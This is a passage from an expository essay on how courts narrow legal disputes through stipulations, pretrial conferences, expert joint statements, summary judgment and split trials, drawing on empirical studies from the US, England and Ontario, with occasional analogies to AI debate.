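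Old Chief nevertheless won, because his concession concerned his legal status. The jurors needed to know only that he was barred from owning guns. The details of the old assault added nothing to the story of the new one, and they could lead jurors to convict him for being violent. The majority held that a judge must not admit such details when the defendant concedes his status and the nature of the old crime could prejudice the jury. Four justices dissented. The exception is narrow, so a defendant who offers to admit that he fired a gun and contest only his intent still cannot keep witnesses to the shooting from testifying.

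One objection to narrowing in general is that even a true concession can deprive the decision-maker of context that bears on the remaining issue. For example, someone told only that a gun went off would struggle to judge what the man holding it intended.

### Experts and lists of issues in England

English civil courts can have expert witnesses do some of the narrowing. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a judge may order the two sides' experts to meet, identify the technical questions and agree on as many as they can. The experts then write a joint statement for the court, listing where they agree and disagree, with brief reasons. Two engineers might agree that the pumps held 10 bar for a minute and 8.5 bar all day, and disagree only about whether bad installation caused the shortfall. The judge can then spend the hearing on that question.

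The experts' agreement does not bind the parties unless they expressly accept it, but a party whose own expert has conceded a point will struggle to contest it. Lawyers therefore have a motive to interfere with the experts' joint statement. In *BDW Trading v Integral Geotechnique* (2018), the judge criticised an expert who had sent a draft of the statement to the client's solicitors and adopted their comments. The statement's value depends on the experts writing it as specialists whose first duty is to the court, a role that neither the parties nor their lawyers can be expected to fill.

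In the Commercial Court in London, which handles large business disputes, the parties' lawyers list which points are disputed and which are agreed before the judge plans the case. The court's guide calls for neutral wording, because a question such as "Did the seller knowingly ship defective pumps?" already favours one side. The list helps the judge decide what evidence and how much time the case needs, but the pleadings still define the claims.

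Employment tribunals, where many people appear without a lawyer and the written claims may be rudimentary, rely more heavily on such lists. In *Parekh v London Borough of Brent* (2012), the Court of Appeal said that an agreed list will generally limit the hearing to the issues on it. It added that a tribunal need not follow the list if doing so would stop it from deciding the case according to the law and the evidence. English tribunals can therefore correct a bad list more freely than American judges can change a final pretrial order.

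Parties can end up fighting over the list itself. Since 2019, parties in the business courts have had to agree on a separate list of issues for disclosure, the questions on which each side must search its files for documents. In *McParland v Whitehead* (2020), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge of those courts, complained that some litigants were using the new procedure to attack their opponents, and warned that they could expect to pay costs for doing so.

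### The Rule 16 conference and the pretrial order

Both parties must agree to a stipulation, but American judges can press for one at a pretrial conference, a meeting with the lawyers before trial. The Circuit Court in Detroit began to require such meetings in 1929, and the idea became Rule 16 of the Federal Rules in 1938. Today the rule lets a judge call in the lawyers to simplify the issues, remove frivolous claims and defences, and obtain admissions that make proof unnecessary. The judge may also order a separate trial of one issue. Each party must give at least one of its lawyers the authority to make stipulations, so nobody can delay an answer by saying that the client has to decide.

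After a conference the judge issues an order that controls the rest of the case unless the judge changes it. The order after the final pretrial conference is the strictest, since the judge may modify it only to prevent "manifest injustice". It replaces the pleadings, so a buyer whose answer raised both a release and defective pumps normally loses the release defence if the buyer's lawyer leaves it out of the final order. *The Elements of Case Management* (Hirsch, 1991), a guide for federal judges, puts "Defining and narrowing the issues" first among the tasks of the final conference. The order's strictness works against this aim, because a cautious lawyer will list every conceivable issue to avoid losing one.

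A judge can get past some of this caution by asking questions. *Reviving Rules 16 and 26* (2025), an article in the journal *Judicature*, recommends telephone conferences of 30 minutes to an hour near the start of a case. In one recent case, the complaint and the answer appeared to conflict over which state's law applied. When the judge questioned the lawyers, they turned out to agree, so nobody had to file motions on a complicated question. The article also describes an employer in a discrimination suit whose standard list of defences states both that it never replaced the dismissed worker and that it replaced her with someone of the same race or sex. Pleading rules allow this inconsistency, but the judge can ask at the conference which statement is true.

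Judges have disagreed about the purpose of pretrial conferences from the beginning. Galanter's *The emergence of the judge as a mediator in civil cases* traces how their views changed. Edson Sunderland, a leading scholar of procedure, thought conferences should mainly identify and eliminate issues for trial, and in 1944 the federal judges' governing body endorsed the view that settlements were only a by-product. Some state judges were already using conferences to name a figure and urge both sides to accept it. In a 1950s survey, a Wisconsin judge said he exerted all the pressure he could without seeming prejudiced or actually compelling anyone to settle. Rule 16 has listed settlement as a proper subject for conferences since 1983. The difference between the two aims matters for interpreting the experiments, because a settlement removes the whole trial, while narrowing the issues should make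 the trial shorter or better.

### New Jersey and Ontario

Maurice Rosenberg, an American law professor, ran the first large test of pretrial conferences, on personal injury cases in the New Jersey state courts between 1960 and 1962. One group of cases had to have a conference, while in the other the lawyers could have one if they asked. *The Impact of Pretrial Conferences* (Stevenson, Watson and Weissman, 1977) summarises the results. Compulsory conferences did not shorten the average trial or increase the number of settlements. They made the court less efficient, because they took up judges' time without saving any. They did seem to improve the trials that took place. Lawyers were better prepared and presented the opposing theories more clearly, the evidence had fewer gaps and repetitions, and surprise tactics were less common.

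Stevenson and colleagues call the experiment only "partially" controlled because lawyers could ask for a conference, which turned two groups into three: cases with a compulsory conference, cases with a requested one, and cases with none. Lawyers who asked may have had harder cases or been more diligent, so a comparison of cases with and without a conference could reflect those differences. The New Jersey figures are better evidence about making conferences compulsory than about the effect of holding one. If lawyers already asked for a conference wherever it would help, requiring one in the remaining cases would add little.

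The Ontario researchers tried to avoid this problem. Between April 1976 and May 1977, they took cases from the top of Toronto's waiting list for non-jury trials and paired each one with another of the same type (personal injury or other). They chose at random which case in each pair would have a conference, and the lawyers in the other case could not request one. If one case dropped out before the researchers could measure it, they dropped its partner too. The judge at the conference never tried the case, so lawyers could speak frankly without harming their clients at trial.

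These conferences were meant to produce settlements. The judge pointed out the weaknesses on each side and gave an opinion on the likely result. Only if settlement proved impossible did the judge turn to limiting the issues. In the first 161 cases that Stevenson and colleagues analysed, 86% of those with a conference settled, compared with 69% of the others. The final results, which cover 621 cases, are more modest. *Settlement Strategies for Federal District Judges* (Provine, 1986) reports them, citing a 1984 paper by Watson.

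| Estimated effect of a conference | First 161 cases | All 621 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the settlement rate | about 25% | slightly over 10% |
| Judge time saved per case with a conference | 1.2 hours | about 1 hour |
| Extra cases the court could finish in the same time | 50% | 15% |

The saving is real but may not carry over to other courts. The court chose Ontario's four conference judges partly for their enthusiasm. The procedure was also new to the Toronto non-jury list, and the claims were larger than those in New Jersey. In the early figures, the researchers left out about 16 hours that the judges spent preparing for conferences, because they had not counted trial preparation either.

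The court saved time because fewer trials took place, not because the trials were narrower. In the early sample, trials lasted 7.2 hours on average after a conference and 7.5 hours without one, a negligible difference, though only 62 cases went to trial. Neither experiment shows that narrowing the issues shortens the hearing that follows, as its supporters had promised it would. Some evidence from New Jersey suggests that narrowing makes the hearing clearer, but Rosenberg's findings do not settle whether the verdicts were more accurate.

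Settlement conferences also seem to change who gets paid. In the early Ontario sample, plaintiffs recovered something in 95% of the cases with a conference and 80% of those without. All the plaintiffs who settled after a conference received some money. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that judges may have encouraged defendants to pay a little to plaintiffs with very weak cases, but they did not yet want to commit to this explanation. Rosenberg had also found larger recoveries after conferences. A conference can save an hour of a judge's time but lead some defendants to pay for claims that would have failed.

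### When identifying the issues gets in the way

Rosenberg's observers also watched 105 New Jersey conferences but could not determine which techniques worked. Walker and Thibaut (1970), in *An Experimental Examination of Pretrial Conference Techniques*, used a simulation instead. Their 144 participants, law students and recent graduates, worked in pairs as lawyers for two brothers dividing five pieces of inherited land. Each participant had a private table showing how many points every possible dividing line was worth to his client. Each client would get 195 points at trial, so a settlement made sense only if both could do better than that. Walker, a law professor, played the judge and followed a script.

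The researchers varied three things, which gave eight kinds of conference with nine pairs in each. In half the conferences, the brothers cared most about the same piece of land (high conflict), and in the other half they cared most about different ones (low conflict). In half, the judge began by identifying the issues, listing the five pieces in order of how strongly the brothers disagreed over them. The judge told half the pairs to negotiate a package covering all five pieces, and the other half to settle one piece at a time.

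Package negotiation worked better, producing 22 full settlements in 36 conferences, compared with 14 for the piece-by-piece method. Two pieces of land from the low-conflict tables show why. If the brothers divide both near the middle, David gets 99 points and Fred 91. If David takes nearly all of the piece he wants most and Fred takes nearly all of the other, David gets 120 and Fred 95. Pairs that settled one piece at a time never reached this better bargain. They tended to split each piece evenly because neither side could be sure the other would return a favour later.

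Identifying the issues helped slightly when conflict was low, with 13 of 18 pairs settling fully instead of 11. But when conflict was high, only 7 of 18 pairs settled at least part of the dispute, compared with 15 when the issues were not identified. Pairs who had just heard which piece of land divided them most started with that piece, got stuck, left it and came back to it. Walker and Thibaut recommend holding separate conferences for settlement and trial preparation, or at least discussing settlement first.

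The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the experiment had only nine pairs in each kind of conference and a single scripted judge. It also used a narrow idea of an issue, since the judge ranked what the brothers wanted and nobody admitted a fact or dropped a legal argument. Still, the result is a useful warning that the way to narrow a dispute depends on the purpose. The hardest point is a bad place to begin a negotiation, because the parties may be able to settle it by trading concessions on easier points. But when a judge has to decide who is right, the hardest point is often the one worth hearing, and zooming in an AI debate takes the debate judge straight to it.

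### The federal pilot courts

The Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990 required every US federal trial court to adopt a plan for reducing cost and delay. Ten pilot courts had to include certain principles in their plans, among them early management by a judge and limits on discovery. *Just, Speedy, and Inexpensive?* (Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues, 1996), RAND's evaluation of the programme, compared the pilot courts with ten similar courts. It followed more than 12,000 cases from filing to the end and collected answers from about 10,000 lawyers and 5,000 litigants.

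The programme made little difference to the length or cost of cases, or to whether participants thought them fair, largely because the pilot courts barely changed what they did. The Act was vague enough that many judges decided they already complied, some resented Congress for telling them how to run their courts, and the Act had no effective means of enforcement. Six of the ten courts planned to sort cases into tracks by how much management they needed, but only one did so for a substantial number of cases. Judges overwhelmingly told the researchers that they managed cases no differently than before.

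Judges already managed cases differently, so Kakalik and colleagues could also compare cases across judges. Cases that a judge began managing within six months of filing ended about a month and a half sooner. But lawyers worked a median of 95 hours on them instead of 60, and the median cost to each litigant was $12,000 instead of $9,000. The lawyers had extra meetings to attend and documents to write. Once the judge had set a deadline for discovery, many felt they had to begin discovery even in cases that might have settled without it.

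Early management combined with an early trial date and a shorter discovery period looked better. The researchers estimated that this combination could cut the time to completion by about 30% without raising costs, because shorter discovery saved about as much work as early management added. They warned that this is an upper limit, since judges who choose a method probably use it better than judges who are required to use it. "Early management" also covers everything from scheduling to settlement talks, so these figures do not isolate the effect of narrowing the issues.

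### Why belief and evidence differ

Judges and lawyers have remained much more confident than these results justify. Provine describes a 1984 survey of 1,886 lawyers in four federal districts, 85% of whom agreed that a judge's involvement was likely to improve the chances of settlement significantly. She also cites two studies, one comparing six courts and the other 21, that found no gain from judges' efforts to promote settlement. In the larger study, the courts that pushed hardest for settlement were the slowest. Neither study looked closely at what individual judges did, and courts may push harder because they are slow, so the studies do not show that the lawyers were wrong.

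The high settlement rate probably explains much of judges' confidence in pretrial conferences. According to Stevenson and colleagues, between 75% and 85% of lawsuits settled in almost any jurisdiction, with or without a conference. A judge who holds a hundred conferences will see most of the cases settle and will naturally credit the conferences. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, compared this with testing cures for the common cold, which all seem to work because colds go away. Measuring the effect of conferences requires a comparison with similar cases that had none, which judges never see in their ordinary work.

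Judges and lawyers can see when a judge's question makes a party drop a bad defence, but none of these experiments counted dropped defences. Conferences may therefore narrow disputes quite well without saving much time, since lawyers can use the time they gain to argue the remaining issues more thoroughly. The New Jersey trials, which were clearer but no shorter, fit this explanation.

The optimism persists in *Reviving Rules 16 and 26*, which calls the time savings "invaluable" and describes conferences as nearly costless, but supports this with examples instead of measurements. An hour of a judge's time is well spent if it ends a dispute over which state's law applies, but RAND's figures suggest that the cost comes from the lawyers' time.

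### Changes since 2025

On 1 December 2025 the federal courts adopted Rule 16.1, which applies when a judicial panel sends similar lawsuits from across the country to one judge for the stages before trial. A group can contain thousands of claims over a single drug or device, and defendants have long complained that some of the plaintiffs never used the product. Under the rule, the judge should hold an early management conference, and before it should order the parties to report on how they think the case should run. Unless the judge decides otherwise, the report must cover how and when the two sides will exchange information about the factual basis of their claims and defences. After the conference, the judge issues an order that controls the proceedings until the judge changes it.

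The rule addresses a form of narrowing that ordinary conferences can neglect, which is finding out early which claims have any facts behind them. But it mostly says what judges "should" do, which leaves them about as free as the 1990 Act did. Mass litigation commonly takes years, so ten months is too short to tell whether the early exchange removes weak claims or merely gives the parties more to argue about.

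Ontario is moving away from the kind of conference that its own experiment supported. The Civil Rules Review sent its *Final Policy Report* (2025) to the province's chief justice and attorney general on 31 October 2025. According to Mondaq's *Pretrial Procedures and Trial Management Conferences*, the planned reform would take settlement talks out of judges' pretrial conferences and rely more on mediation, held before the parties have spent heavily on preparing for trial. A court could still order a separate settlement conference with a judge where it seemed worthwhile and a judge was available. The plan is close to the separation that Walker and Thibaut proposed in 1970, though the reason seems to be a shortage of judges' time.

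## Summary judgment: testing whether a dispute is real

Summary judgment, unlike a stipulation, does not require both parties to agree. One party files a motion asking the judge to decide all or part of the case without a trial, arguing that no material fact is in real dispute. The judge reads the evidence the parties have gathered and decides whether a trial could change the result.

Courts need summary judgment because a modern defendant can deny nearly every line of a complaint with almost no effort or expense. A debater has less to gain from an empty denial in a zooming debate, because the debate then moves to the denied point.

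Summary judgment began as a remedy for creditors. Haramati's *Procedural History* traces the American rule to an English Act of 1855, which helped people holding unpaid promissory notes and similar documents against debtors who invented defences to delay payment. Parliament extended the remedy to other fixed debts in 1873 and required the plaintiff to swear to the facts in a written statement, or affidavit. The seller of the pumps, who is suing for an agreed price, is the kind of plaintiff those Acts were meant to help. In 1938, Rule 56 of the Federal Rules opened the motion to both sides in every type of civil case, and defendants now file most of these motions.

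### The test, step by step

Under Rule 56, a judge grants summary judgment if there is no genuine dispute about any material fact and the law entitles the moving party to win. For decades, some appeals courts allowed this only if there was not the "slightest doubt" about the facts. *A Quarter-Century of Summary Judgment Practice in Six Federal District Courts* (Cecil, Eyre and colleagues, 2007) repeats a story about a New Orleans trial judge who was reversed so often that he put up a sign reading "No Spitting, No Summary Judgments". In 1986 the Supreme Court decided three cases that still define the test.

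A fact is material if it could affect the outcome under the law that governs the claim, so the judge starts from the elements of the claim. In the pump suit, a dispute about whether the pumps held 10 bar is material, and one about the colour of the crates is not, however many witnesses disagree about it. German judges also ask whether an assertion matters, but American judges usually ask after discovery, when the parties have already paid to collect evidence on every point.

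A dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could decide it in favour of the party opposing the motion. The Court explained this in *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, a political group's libel suit over magazine articles that portrayed it as neo-Nazi and racist. A trace of evidence is not enough, and the judge must apply the standard of proof the jury would use. A public figure suing for libel must show by clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. Evidence that would get the pump seller to trial under the preponderance standard might therefore be too weak for Liberty Lobby.

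*Celotex v. Catrett* (1986) settled who has to produce the evidence. Myrtle Catrett claimed that asbestos products, including some from Celotex, had killed her husband. Celotex argued that she had no evidence he had ever been exposed to its products. A 1970 decision had required the party filing the motion to show that no dispute existed, so Celotex would have had to prove that he was never exposed. The Court held that a defendant need only point out that the plaintiff lacks evidence, because the plaintiff would have to supply that evidence at trial anyway. The plaintiff must then answer with evidence such as testimony, documents or affidavits, and cannot rely on the complaint. A plaintiff who seeks summary judgment on its own claim has a harder task because it bears the burden of proof. Its evidence must be strong enough that no reasonable jury could reject it.

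The Supreme Court sent Catrett's case back, and the appeals court then found that she had enough evidence for a trial. One of the documents in dispute was a letter from her husband's former employer.

In deciding whether a dispute is genuine, the judge must believe the evidence of the party opposing summary judgment and draw reasonable inferences in its favour. *Matsushita v. Zenith* limits which inferences count as reasonable. American television makers accused their Japanese rivals of conspiring for some twenty years to sell at a loss in the United States and drive them out of business. The Court thought the alleged plan made no economic sense, because the companies would have lost money for decades in the hope of a monopoly they might never get. It therefore required stronger evidence than usual, and held that conduct as consistent with ordinary competition as with conspiracy does not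 by itself suggest a conspiracy. The plaintiffs had expert testimony supporting their theory, and four of the nine justices would have let the case go to trial. *Twombly* later applied similar reasoning to complaints.

### Two affidavits about the pumps

Suppose the judge has read the contract and concluded that the pumps had to hold 10 bar in continuous use. The buyer files a motion pointing out that the seller's only evidence is a certificate from a one-minute test, and attaches reports from three engineers who say the pumps burst at 8 bar.

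The seller could answer with an affidavit from its sales director, who swears that the pumps "fully met the contract rating" and that no customer had ever complained. This creates no genuine dispute, because the director did not test the pumps and the first statement only repeats the conclusion the seller has to prove. The lack of complaints doesn't fill the gap, since earlier customers may have run their pumps at 6 bar. The judge would decide for the buyer, and the seller would lose the price without a trial.

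The seller might instead submit an affidavit from its test engineer. She swears that she picked six of the forty pumps at random and ran each at 10 bar for eight hours two days before delivery, and she attaches the gauge readings. A reasonable jury could believe her and infer that the other 34 pumps were like the six. The judge must therefore send the question of the rating to trial. Even if the buyer's three engineers are better qualified and seem more convincing, the jury decides which engineers to believe.

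The seller may be unable to answer because the buyer has all the pumps in its warehouse. Florida Justice's *FRCP 56 Summary Judgment*, an online guide to the rule, says that a party can file an affidavit explaining specifically why it cannot yet present essential facts. The judge can then postpone the decision or allow time for more discovery. Without this exception, a party could win by keeping evidence from its opponent.

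### Settling some points and leaving the rest

Rule 56 also lets a party seek judgment on one claim or defence, or on part of one, which is called partial summary judgment. If the buyer has pleaded that the seller released it from the debt, but cannot produce a signed release or anyone who saw one, the seller can have that defence removed, leaving only the dispute over the pumps for trial.

Under Rule 56(g), a judge who does not grant everything a motion asks for may issue an order stating that a particular material fact is not genuinely in dispute and treating it as established in the case. For example, the order might record that forty pumps arrived on 3 March, which would have the same effect at trial as a stipulation.

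The drafting committee's note on the current rule says that a party should be able to accept facts for the purposes of a motion without the court treating them as established. The party may expect to defeat the motion on one strong point and not want to pay for a reply on the others. A defendant who demurred at common law had no such protection. The note also allows a judge to leave an undisputed fact open if other evidence at trial may clarify it.

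Some courts make the parties separate agreed facts from disputed ones in writing. In the federal court in Chicago, a local rule adopted in 1984 and tightened in 1987 requires the party moving for summary judgment to list the facts it considers undisputed in short numbered paragraphs, each citing evidence. The opponent must answer paragraph by paragraph. The format resembles the German Basisdokument, except that the court uses it to decide whether to hold a trial and the entries must cite evidence.

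In *Questioning the Efficiency of Summary Judgment*, Rave (2006) doubts that partial judgments save much. A defendant has little reason to attack a single issue when a motion on the whole case costs only slightly more and makes the plaintiff respond to all of it. Even if the judge removes one issue, the lawyers still have to choose a jury and prepare their witnesses. The argument is good for the pump suit, where the release would have taken an hour of testimony. It is weaker where one issue needs its own experts, since removing that issue also removes the cost of preparing them.

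### The English test

Under Part 24 of the Civil Procedure Rules, English judges may give summary judgment against a party that has no real prospect of succeeding on a claim, a defence or an issue, provided there is no other compelling reason for a trial. In *Swain v Hillman*, a leading case on the test, Lord Woolf explained that a "real" prospect is one that is not fanciful, so the party's success need not be likely.

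Later judges added guidance similar to the American rules on evidence. The judge must not hold a "mini-trial" on the documents, but need not accept everything a witness says if records from the time contradict it. The judge can also consider evidence that the parties can reasonably be expected to have by the time of trial. The statement from the pump seller's engineer would probably be enough to avoid summary judgment in England as well as in America, but an English judge could reject it if her own test log showed that all six pumps had failed.

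The larger difference is who would decide the case at trial. Most English civil cases have no jury, so the judge is predicting what another judge would decide. An American judge in a jury case has to ask what twelve jurors, or as few as six, could reasonably believe. When a defence looks weak but possible, English judges can also allow it to continue on condition that the defendant pays money into court.

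### How often courts use it

Florida Justice's guide claims that most federal cases end in summary judgment. The records show a much lower figure. Cecil and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Federal Judicial Center, examined the dockets (official lists of filings and rulings) of about 15,000 cases that ended between 1975 and 2000 in six federal trial courts. Leaving out suits by prisoners, they found:

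| Share of cases with | 1975 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one summary judgment motion | 12% | 21% |
| A motion granted in whole or in part | 6% | 12% |
| Summary judgment ending the case | 3.7% | 7.8% |

The difference between the last two rows gives a rough measure of narrowing. In 2000, about 4% of cases had a successful motion that left something for the parties to try or settle. Summary judgment was about twice as likely to end a case as to narrow it. Many cases in the sample ended before anyone could have filed a motion, so the rates among seriously contested cases must be higher.

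Defendants filed 2,526 summary judgment motions and plaintiffs filed 967. In 2000, judges granted 49% of defendants' motions in whole or in part, up from 40% in 1986. Plaintiffs' motions succeeded between 29% and 36% of the time. About 29% of all motions had no recorded ruling, often because the parties had settled first. Among defendants' motions that did receive a ruling in 2000, judges granted at least part of about 69%. Defendants did best in civil rights cases, with 2.6 successful motions for every one denied, compared with 1.3 in injury cases.

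Cecil and colleagues found that most of the rise in summary judgment motions came before 1986, although many lawyers believe that the three Supreme Court decisions of that year caused a surge in summary judgment. They found no statistically significant change in the success rate of either side's motions after allowing for differences between courts and types of case. They suspect that judges' growing involvement in managing cases contributed more to the rise in motions than the Court's decisions did.

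Some earlier beliefs about summary judgment came from poor data. A study from the 1970s found motions in only 4% of cases in the Chicago court, but a third of the cases were still open when it counted. Cecil's team sampled the same court and period after the cases had ended and found motions in 11.6%. *The Pretrial Rush to Judgment* (Miller, 2003), a prominent critique of the 1986 decisions, relied on a student's paper that reported a rise in the success rate in the Philadelphia court from 45% to 75% after 1986. The student's paper compared court dockets from before the decisions with published opinions from afterwards. Judges rarely publish opinions when they deny a motion, so the rate would have appeared to rise even if nothing had changed.

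*Summary Judgment Without Illusions* cites a 2008 analysis by the Federal Judicial Center that put the summary judgment rate at just over 4% in 2006, with great variation between courts and types of case. That is lower than the 7.8% of cases that ended by summary judgment in the six courts, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Even the lower figure is well above the trial rate. Gensler and Rosenthal (2013), in *The Reappearing Judge*, report that only 1.2% of federal civil cases ended during or after a trial in 2012.

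### Does the motion save work?

Supporters usually justify summary judgment by its efficiency. Judges can already apply the same standard at trial to take a case away from the jury if the evidence is too weak. Rave concludes that summary judgment only lets them do this earlier, so it has to save more resources than it uses.

His basic calculation compares the trials that the motions avoid with the cost of all the motions, including the failures. Let *T* be the cost of trying all the cases in which a party files a motion, *r* the share of motions that end the case, and *S* the total cost of the motions. The device saves work if

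*r* × *T* > *S*.

Suppose lawyers file summary judgment motions in 100 cases. Each motion takes everyone involved 30 hours in total, and each trial would take 100 hours. The motions take 3,000 hours, so without other savings, more than 30 must succeed to save time overall. If only 25 succeed, they save 2,500 hours, a net loss of 500. If judges also grant ten motions in part, and each partial grant shortens a trial by a fifth, the total saved rises to 2,700 hours. If five more cases settle because the judge denied the motion, it reaches 3,200 hours, 200 more than the motions took.

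The numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on cases in which the motion fails. The calculation also assumes that all 100 cases would otherwise have gone to trial. If half would have settled anyway, the saving falls by about half and the motions lose money again.

Figures on litigation costs are old and scarce. Rave cites a 1983 study by David Trubek and colleagues, who examined 1,649 ordinary lawsuits and found that a trial added an average of only 6.7 hours to a lawyer's work. If half of all motions replaced such a trial, each motion would save each lawyer an average of about 3.4 hours, which is hardly enough time to read the other side's affidavits. The researchers excluded very large cases, whose trials can last for weeks and where a motion could save far more time.

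The comparison looks better for the courts. A RAND study from the same year found that a case with a jury trial cost the government about three times as much as one that ended before trial, and a case tried by a judge alone cost about twice as much. Summary judgment may therefore save public money while adding to the litigants' bills, which is similar to what RAND later found about early case management.

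None of these studies measured how long a judge spends on a motion. Maurice Rosenberg, who had run the New Jersey experiment on pretrial conferences, complained in *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure in Action* (1989) that nobody even knew how many cases ended through such motions. Cecil and colleagues filled part of that gap, but dockets record the date of a ruling, not the hours spent on it.

### What the motion does to settlements

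*Against Summary Judgment (2007)* makes the critics' most important claim, that most cases now decided on a motion would settle early if the only alternative were a trial. A defendant who has a chance of winning on the motion has a reason to wait, and both sides keep spending in the meantime. The delay is expensive because most of the cost of a lawsuit arises before trial. The article also argues that judges under pressure to clear their caseloads will lean toward granting motions, which favours defendants.

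Rave, drawing on a 1990 analysis by Samuel Issacharoff and George Loewenstein, describes a second effect, which is that a denied motion can make settlement somewhat less likely. Suppose the pumps cost $100,000, both sides think the seller has an even chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. The seller should accept anything above $30,000 and the buyer should pay anything up to $70,000, so they can settle anywhere in a $40,000 range. If the buyer's motion forces the seller to spend $8,000 on evidence that it can reuse at trial, the seller has only $12,000 left to spend. Once the judge denies the motion, the seller should refuse anything below $38,000, which shrinks the range to $32,000.

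The parties could also have settled before the motion, when both faced the cost of arguing it. Issacharoff and Loewenstein could not determine whether two chances to settle, each with a narrow range, produce more settlements than one chance with a wide range.

Defenders reply that parties often fail to settle because both are too optimistic. In *The Efficiency of Summary Judgment*, Brunet (2012) calls the motion the most useful pretrial device because it clarifies the facts and the law in dispute. It also involves the judge in a case he or she might otherwise have left to the lawyers. Rave accepts part of this argument. The seller's engineer must set out her evidence in full, and both sides learn something about their chances if the judge refuses to dismiss it. Brunet adds that a plaintiff who survives a motion can demand more money to settle, which should discourage defendants from filing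 weak motions.

Judges may be able to get the same information with less work by meeting the lawyers before anyone writes a summary judgment motion. Gensler and Rosenthal, a federal trial judge, recommend such meetings, which they believe take far less time than written motions and can be more informative. Many judges in the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan, already required them, and that court had the lowest overall rate of summary judgment motions in the study by Cecil and colleagues. The researchers thought the meetings might explain the low rate, since a motion that a lawyer drops after a conversation never appears on the docket. They could not test this, and the court's reputation for punishing lawyers who filed groundless papers may also have discouraged motions.

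On this evidence, summary judgment probably saves work in long, expensive cases where one party has no proof of an element. It has not been shown to save the parties money in ordinary suits.

### When judges disagree about whether there is a dispute

The calculations so far treat a granted motion as correct. Rave adds the cost of errors to his formula and points out that the cost depends on the kind of error. A trial can correct a wrongly denied motion, but a party that loses on a wrongly granted one has to appeal, without having had the chance to question the other side's witnesses in front of a jury.

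A judge applying this test has to imagine what a reasonable jury could find, so the test is less objective than it sounds. The four dissenters in *Matsushita* thought a reasonable jury could find a conspiracy. Unless those four justices were unreasonable, it is hard to see how the majority could be sure that no reasonable jury would agree with them.

*Scott v. Harris* (2007) shows this problem unusually clearly. In 2001 a Georgia deputy tried to stop Victor Harris for driving 73 miles per hour where the limit was 55, and Harris fled. After a high-speed chase, another deputy, Timothy Scott, pushed Harris's car from behind. The car crashed, and Harris was left paralysed. He sued Scott for using excessive force, and Scott asked for summary judgment.

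The lower courts refused summary judgment. As the test normally requires, they accepted Harris's account, in which he had stayed in control of his car on mostly empty roads and was little danger to anyone. The Supreme Court reversed them, eight to one. A camera in a police car had filmed the chase, and Justice Scalia wrote that the film so plainly contradicted Harris's story that no reasonable jury could believe it. The Court put the video on its website so that readers could judge for themselves.

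Justice Stevens watched the same video and saw drivers who had pulled over because they heard the sirens, much as they would for an ambulance. He noted that the four lower-court judges had not seen the danger his colleagues saw. He argued that if judges could disagree so strongly about the film, reasonable jurors could too.

Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman tested this in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009). They showed the video to a diverse sample of 1,350 Americans and asked how dangerous the chase was, who was at fault, and whether the police were justified in risking Harris's life to end it. A majority agreed with the Court on the main questions, but the answers differed sharply between groups. Black respondents, people on low incomes, residents of the Northeast, and self-described liberals and Democrats tended to see the facts more favourably to Harris. Respondents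 with more hierarchical and individualistic values tended to side with the police.

The researchers attribute these differences to people's tendency to see disputed facts in ways that support their own group. They thought the outcome of the case might be defensible but objected to the Court's claim that only one view of the video was reasonable. A survey answer is weaker evidence than a verdict because the respondents did not hear witnesses or discuss the video as a jury would. Harris would also normally have needed a unanimous jury to win, and a minority view in a survey doesn't show that he could have got one. Still, the experiment makes it hard to dismiss the disagreement as a few people's failure to pay attention.

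*Race to Judgment*, a study of how trial courts have used the decision, notes that the Supreme Court did not expressly change the rules on summary judgment. Scholars disagreed about whether the decision would encourage judges to grant more motions of every kind or would matter only in cases with similar facts.

Kahan, Hoffman and Braman suggest that before ruling that no reasonable juror could disagree, a judge should picture the people who might. If they are a recognisable part of the community, with experiences and values that explain their view, the judge should hesitate to take the case from the jury. Judges who follow this advice will hold more trials, including some in which the jury sees the evidence just as the judge did.

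## Deciding one issue at a time: what split trials save and what they change

A judge who refuses summary judgment because a dispute is real can still avoid hearing all of it. In a split, or bifurcated, trial, the court hears and decides one issue before the others, and that decision may make the rest unnecessary. Rule 42(b) of the Federal Rules lets a judge order a separate trial of any issue for convenience, to avoid prejudice, or to save time and money. English judges have a similar power and can choose the order of the issues, and arbitrators also split hearings.

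The usual split separates liability from damages. Suppose the worker injured by one of the pumps sues the seller. Liability depends on whether the pump was defective and whether the defect caused the accident. Damages depend on his medical bills, lost earnings and pain. In an ordinary, or unitary, trial, the jury hears both the engineers and the doctors, then decides everything. If it finds that the pump was sound, the doctors' testimony was unnecessary. In a split trial, the jury first hears the engineers and decides liability. It hears the doctors only if the worker wins at that stage and the two sides still cannot agree on a sum. The same jury normally stays for both stages.

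Federal judges rarely split trials in ordinary suits. Gensler's *Bifurcation Unbound* (2000) traces their reluctance largely to a 1966 drafting committee note, which encouraged split trials where experience had shown them to be useful but warned against ordering them routinely. Most judges have treated the note as a presumption against splitting, and Gensler argues that they should drop that presumption.

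### When a split saves time

Let *L* be the number of days the liability evidence takes and *D* the number for damages. A unitary trial takes *L* + *D* days. In a split trial the court reaches damages only with some probability *p*, and may then have to hear *k* extra days of repeated evidence. For example, the worker may have to describe the accident again so that the doctors' testimony makes sense. On average, a split trial therefore takes

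*L* + *p*(*D* + *k*) days.

With *L* = 3, *D* = 2, *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.5, the split trial averages 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 4.25 days, compared with 5 for the unitary trial. Half of the split trials end after 3 days, and the other half last 5.5 days.

Splitting saves time when *p*(*D* + *k*) is less than *D*, or equivalently when *p* is below *D*/(*D* + *k*), which is 0.8 in the example. If nine trials in ten went on to damages, the average would rise to 5.25 days, a quarter of a day longer than without the split. If *p* stays at 0.5, the split would lose time only if the repeated evidence took more than two days, which is the length of the damages evidence itself.

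The probability *p* is lower than the plaintiff's chance of winning on liability, because many defendants settle once they have lost on liability. If the worker wins 60% of the time and half of those cases then settle, *p* is 0.3 and the average falls to 3.75 days. A split can therefore save time even when the plaintiff is likely to win, and Gensler criticises a federal judge in Indiana who refused to split a trial because the defendant had not shown that it was likely to win.

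### Which issue goes first

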